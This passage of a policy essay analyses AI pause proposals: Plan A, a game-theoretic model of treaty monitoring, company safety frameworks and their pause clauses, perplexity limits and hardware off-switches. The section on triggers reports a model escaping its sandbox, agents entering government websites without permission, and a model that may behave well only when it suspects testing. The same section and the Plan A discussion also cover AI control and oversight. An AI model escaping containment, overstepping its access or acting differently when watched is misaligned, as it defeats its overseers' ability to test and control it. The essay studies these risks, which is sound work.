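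The historical precedents are not very reassuring for Plan A. It calls for more chips in monitored data centres because governments can guard hardware more easily than ideas. Extra computing power would also let developers choose less efficient but safer designs.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast runaway AI progress would be if the agreement then failed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such progress about five times faster. Compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Runaway progress that would have taken a year before the agreement would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

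Plan A's remedy is for each country to build its new data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because both countries would lose their data centres and the cheater might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

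### A model of the time left to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how growing compute would affect a pause. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, and starts when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period.

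The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less and less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how much faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying closes 13.2% of the gap a month and is initially 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, *T* is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months.

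If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts, it catches up faster the later it restarts, because compute in Gan's model doubles every six months even during the pause. With a later restart, inspectors therefore need more intensive and more expensive monitoring to have the same chance of finding the secret work in time.

| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Each country's gain from cooperating |
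|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The costs follow from values that Gan assigns to the outcomes. For each country, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 before subtracting the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating without being stopped is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both are racing again.

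Suppose inspectors would find secret work at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance that they find nothing in time is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating is then worth 1.0 + 2.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> on average, and it does not pay if

1.0 + 2.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The smallest workable window is therefore

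*w* = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, so the countries would no longer agree to pay for it.

Different terms could make the agreement last longer. If the follower also had to do as much safety research as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under cooperation could fall from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperating would then be worth more, a window of 5.44 months would be enough, and the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the limit to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If the leader needs a month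 to restart, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

Deterrence in this model is weaker than most governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on the assumed values, but a cautious government might want at most a 10% chance of undetected cheating. This would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, it would cost about 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from cooperating.

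The payoffs and risks are assumed rather than estimated. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, and the 75% risk of catastrophe from the leader's full-speed development is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Other assumptions can make an agreement impossible. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. When Gan uses the scenario's higher risks, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart.

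The benefit of pausing is just as uncertain. In the main version of the model, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a 24-month mutual pause reduces it to 7%. But this version assumes that the first country to complete its takeoff can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

The dates should therefore not guide policy, but the reason the window shrinks is easier to accept. During a mutual pause, both countries' AI models can stay the same, but cheating becomes quicker if compute keeps growing. If both countries also stopped adding compute, the window in this model would stop shrinking. This supports Forethought's preference for limiting chips first.

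Gan also looks at when a leader should pause if it has to do so alone. In an 18-month takeoff, the leader does best to pause at the start, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. In a 36-month takeoff, it does best to pause at month 14.8, which reduces the risk from 87% to 49%. In both cases the leader can pause for only about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The length of the takeoff is unknown. The AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months, but also a 10% chance that the takeoff will last longer than 3.6 years in one version and 15.5 years in another. Even the earlier of Gan's two pauses begins when the takeoff does, so the result does not show whether governments should pause before AI can automate machine learning engineering.

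### Plan A and an immediate halt

Plan A and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would both begin with the United States and China, and both call for counting chips and putting them in monitored data centres. They differ mainly in how capable they would allow AI to become before progress stops.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the agreement | As soon as governments will accept one | 2029 |
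| Where AI progress stops | Before AI can automate AI research | At the level of top human experts, in 2035 |
| Length of the halt | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Five years, or longer if safety problems remain |
| Very capable AI doing safety research | Too risky to rely on | Central to the plan |

Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Plan A's five years are more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Forethought points out that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in both chips and methods, and in Gan's model rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to cheating. Gan's figures apply to less capable AI than Plan A would have in 2035, so they can't be used to predict when the plan would fail. But they show how much the plan would depend on cheap monitoring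 or the threat to destroy data centres.

Both sides expect current safety methods to be inadequate for superintelligence. They disagree about whether people could safely use AI as capable as the best human experts. Under Plan A, such AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out, while people and other AIs watched them. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that this would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers, but that the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to stop altogether. Plan A's proponents worry that a complete shutdown would be hard to agree on and unstable, though they said when they published the plan that a shutdown might even be better.

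Plan A's dates may already be too late by Kokotajlo's own forecast. In July 2026, his median estimate for when AI would fully automate AI research was the end of 2028. By that estimate, there is about an even chance that this will happen before the 2029 agreement, in which case the treaty would begin after the runaway progress it was meant to prevent had become possible.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development "as soon as possible". Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, wants the United States to pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or a longer shutdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants slower progress but considers a pause "both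 infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Plan A team is now much closer to Scher and colleagues on when to stop.

An American pause would leave little time for the negotiations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while Gan's model puts it at 12 months. Astral Codex Ten reports that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop, so China could catch up before the equipment was ready. Until then, the two governments would have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching off many of the chips or giving inspectors constant access to them.

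Plan A and the treaty both need the preparation Barnett recommends, so governments can start it before they agree on how capable AI should be when the pause begins.

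## Can conditional commitments take hold in time?

Governments and companies that cannot agree on a date for a pause may still agree on what would justify one. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both promise to stop if a model shows a particular ability. The promise is useful only if someone notices the ability early enough and those who made the promise keep it.

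### The parts of the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A company whose model can do this must stop users from getting such help and thieves from stealing the model. If the company cannot do both, it must delay release or further development.

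Each part of such a promise can fail separately:

- The trigger has to be something people can observe. "Severe risk" leaves too much to argue about.
- Somebody has to measure it, often enough and with tests that are hard to fool.
- The response has to specify what stops, which could be public release, use inside the company or training.
- Somebody needs the authority to order the response, preferably not the person whose product it delays.
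- The lead time of the response has to be shorter than the warning.
- Breaking the promise has to cost more than keeping it.

As with a sea wall, the trigger has to allow for the lead time. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and that scores rise by 2 points a month. The safeguards take four months to install, the company tests every three months, and a test may understate the model's ability by 5 points. The trigger should then be at

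100 − 2 × (4 + 3) − 5 = 81.

If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, the trigger should be at 67, and a company that leaves it at 81 may be too late.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had such a margin. The company promised to test a model whenever its effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and it aimed for tests that would give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would narrowly pass one test and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would then have about two months to install the safeguards.

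The penalty for breaking a promise is still small. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. By June 2026 Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, nearly a million times the maximum fine for one violation. Reputation may matter more than fines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. These employees might leave if the company dropped those practices.

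### How the pause clauses changed

Companies usually put these promises in a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one by 2025. Developers can use their frameworks to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's framework is the oldest, and its pause clause has changed a lot.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | Exception |
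|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model of that ability | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project |
| October 2024 | If neither the required safeguards nor temporary substitutes were good enough | It might lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe significant | No promise to pause if rivals were level or ahead |

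The company also narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model it held to that standard. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

The 2026 version promised more openness and said safety efforts would match those of rivals, but *What's Happening Now* says it leaves Anthropic "significantly less constrained than before". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar exception for rivals' behaviour.

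Kaplan's position has some merit. If one company stops and its rivals do not, the world may be no safer, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is worth little. But the new condition may seldom apply. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and if each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none has to pause.

The revisions also show why a conditional promise can weaken over time. It is easiest to make when the trigger is far away. By the time the trigger is near, the company has more customers, investors and rivals, so the promise is harder to keep. The promise was supposed to preserve the chance to decline the technology, but that chance can still close if the company becomes less willing to keep its promise.

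Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard.

The researchers found the wording on pauses especially loose. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

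The scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. A company with a vague policy might still stop when it matters. But an outsider could not tell from most of these documents when a company was obliged to stop, so nobody could show that it had broken its commitment.

### Would the triggers fire in time?

OpenAI has paused training twice, both times in response to an incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. OpenAI paused again in September after agents had gone into government websites without permission. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

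These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. They are less encouraging about whether triggers can work in time, because the pauses came after the models had misbehaved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Like the biologists' condition for ending their moratorium in 1975, this condition sets no threshold, and OpenAI alone would decide when it was met.

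A trigger that fires before an incident depends on tests, and the models have become harder to test. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, but testers cannot easily rule out that it does.

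Suppose that a model would misbehave in 10% of certain real situations, where it never suspects it is being tested. If it behaved the same way in tests, 100 tests would almost certainly expose it. But if it suspected 96% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of all tests, and 100 tests would have a 67% chance of finding nothing.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on evidence withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was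 weaker than it looked from outside.

If the main reason to think the models are safe is their limited ability, that reason gets weaker with each new model. A trigger should therefore depend on what a model can do, without waiting for signs of harmful intent. Ability is also somewhat easier to measure than intent, because success at a task shows that the model can do it. A failure proves less, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it.

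### What the 2026 proposals require

In June 2026 Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a model but gave few specifics. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the means to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

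Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators inside the company should make its measurements more trustworthy, but Amodei asked them only to check and report, and didn't give them the authority to stop a training run.

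On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Such early deadlines are unusual and welcome, but the auditors are due a month before the standards, and neither deadline requires any company to pause.

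Anthropic took two steps alongside Amodei's second essay on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, and can extend that delay if its safety work is not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the training delay, so it is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses.

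The 14-day wait has a simple trigger, since the company has to know only that a model advances the frontier, not whether it is dangerous. But the wait is too short to add much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits would then add only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and could presumably end it at any time.

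According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, and would let government or licensed testers stop a model even inside a company. That would supply the authority that the companies' frameworks lack. The law was still an outline at the end of November, so no one could count on it for any lead time.

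### OpenAI's yardstick

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They meant their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, as a starting point for shared standards. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

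For the measurement, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If the model gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the word fragment that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* fragments

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive partly because it does not depend on how a finished model behaves when it detects a possible test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

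The first results show that a limit might give little warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have given 27 months' notice at the old rate, but gives less than four months at the new one.

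Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. He values the measure for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could easily game it. Limiting the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

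Ivanov's study of downloadable models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests how large that gap is. Ivanov found that models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best downloadable models overall. If frontier models behave the same way, a strict cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

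Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, which competitors presumably cannot use, so a shared limit would need a common test set that no company had trained on, and somebody independent to keep it secret.

### Chinese objections and the charge of self-interest

The proposals from American companies depend on the American lead over China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. If the lead is six to twelve months, the United States could delay on its own for at most that long without falling behind.

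According to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, the Chinese government described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he also wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports. To Beijing, his call for a slowdown looks like a request to stay behind. A ban on testing multiple warheads in 1970 would similarly have preserved an American lead. President Trump gave the Chinese little reason to think otherwise when he rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

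Others suspect a commercial motive behind Anthropic's June proposal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the proposal came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

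Since then both companies have met part of that challenge. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, when the leading companies can be only a few months apart. Both gave something up, though perhaps not much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day Amodei announced the waiting period. A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. DuPont helped phase out CFCs partly because it could profit from the substitutes, and the phase-out still helped the ozone layer.

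The charge of self-interest is therefore a poor argument against slowing down, but a good one against letting the companies choose the trigger, do the measuring and decide when to resume. Karpf mainly asks who should set the pace, and he does not think it should be Amodei.

### Building a pause button

A promise to pause later is of little use if nobody has the means to carry it out. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building those means first, in the form of a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size. One of them is from PauseAI, a campaign group. Their plan has three parts:

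- Hardware controls would limit what chips can do. A chip might refuse to exceed a set amount of computation, to connect to too many others, or to keep working once its licence expired.
- A registry would track chips from the factory to the user, and sellers would have to check who their customers were.
- Laws and treaties would set the limits and control exports and production.

They prefer to use the amount of computation as the trigger, rather than tests of dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. One ceiling they mention is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s, performing 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, would reach this ceiling in 28 hours. An inspector who visited once a month would usually arrive too late, so they want limits built into the hardware.

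Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the ceiling whenever a model matches the performance of earlier models with less computation. They also recommend a large safety margin, because tests of what models can do are imprecise. But the panel would learn of such a model only after somebody had trained it.

Building the controls in advance mainly shortens the lead time. In the earlier example, a technology has a 0.2 probability of doing 100 in damage, and declining it costs 10. Suppose that a trigger fires six months before the damage, but building the controls takes 18 months. A promise alone then achieves nothing, and the expected loss is 20. If the controls are already built, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10, or 2, so they are worth up to 18. If the trigger fails to fire half the time, however, the expected loss with the controls is 11, and they are worth at most 9.

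That sum leaves out the harm the button could do. A government that can switch off dangerous training runs can also switch off a foreign rival's hospitals or a critic's business, and it could use the registry to find out who owned the chips. Criminals might find a way to use the button too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia replied the following month, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that a built-in off switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the danger is real. In the example with the unreliable trigger, a 9% chance of misuse doing 100 in damage would cancel the whole benefit.

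An off switch could also make a pause too easy. Officials might use it in trade disputes, as some feared after the export order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. Requiring two governments or a court to agree would reduce that risk, but it would slow an urgent pause.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready to use. The registry is closer to practical use, and it is less dangerous because it cannot switch anything off. The case for starting early is also strongest for the registry, because one that opens in 2030 will have to find chips that people bought, resold or smuggled years before, while engineers can still add a hardware limit to the next generation of chips.
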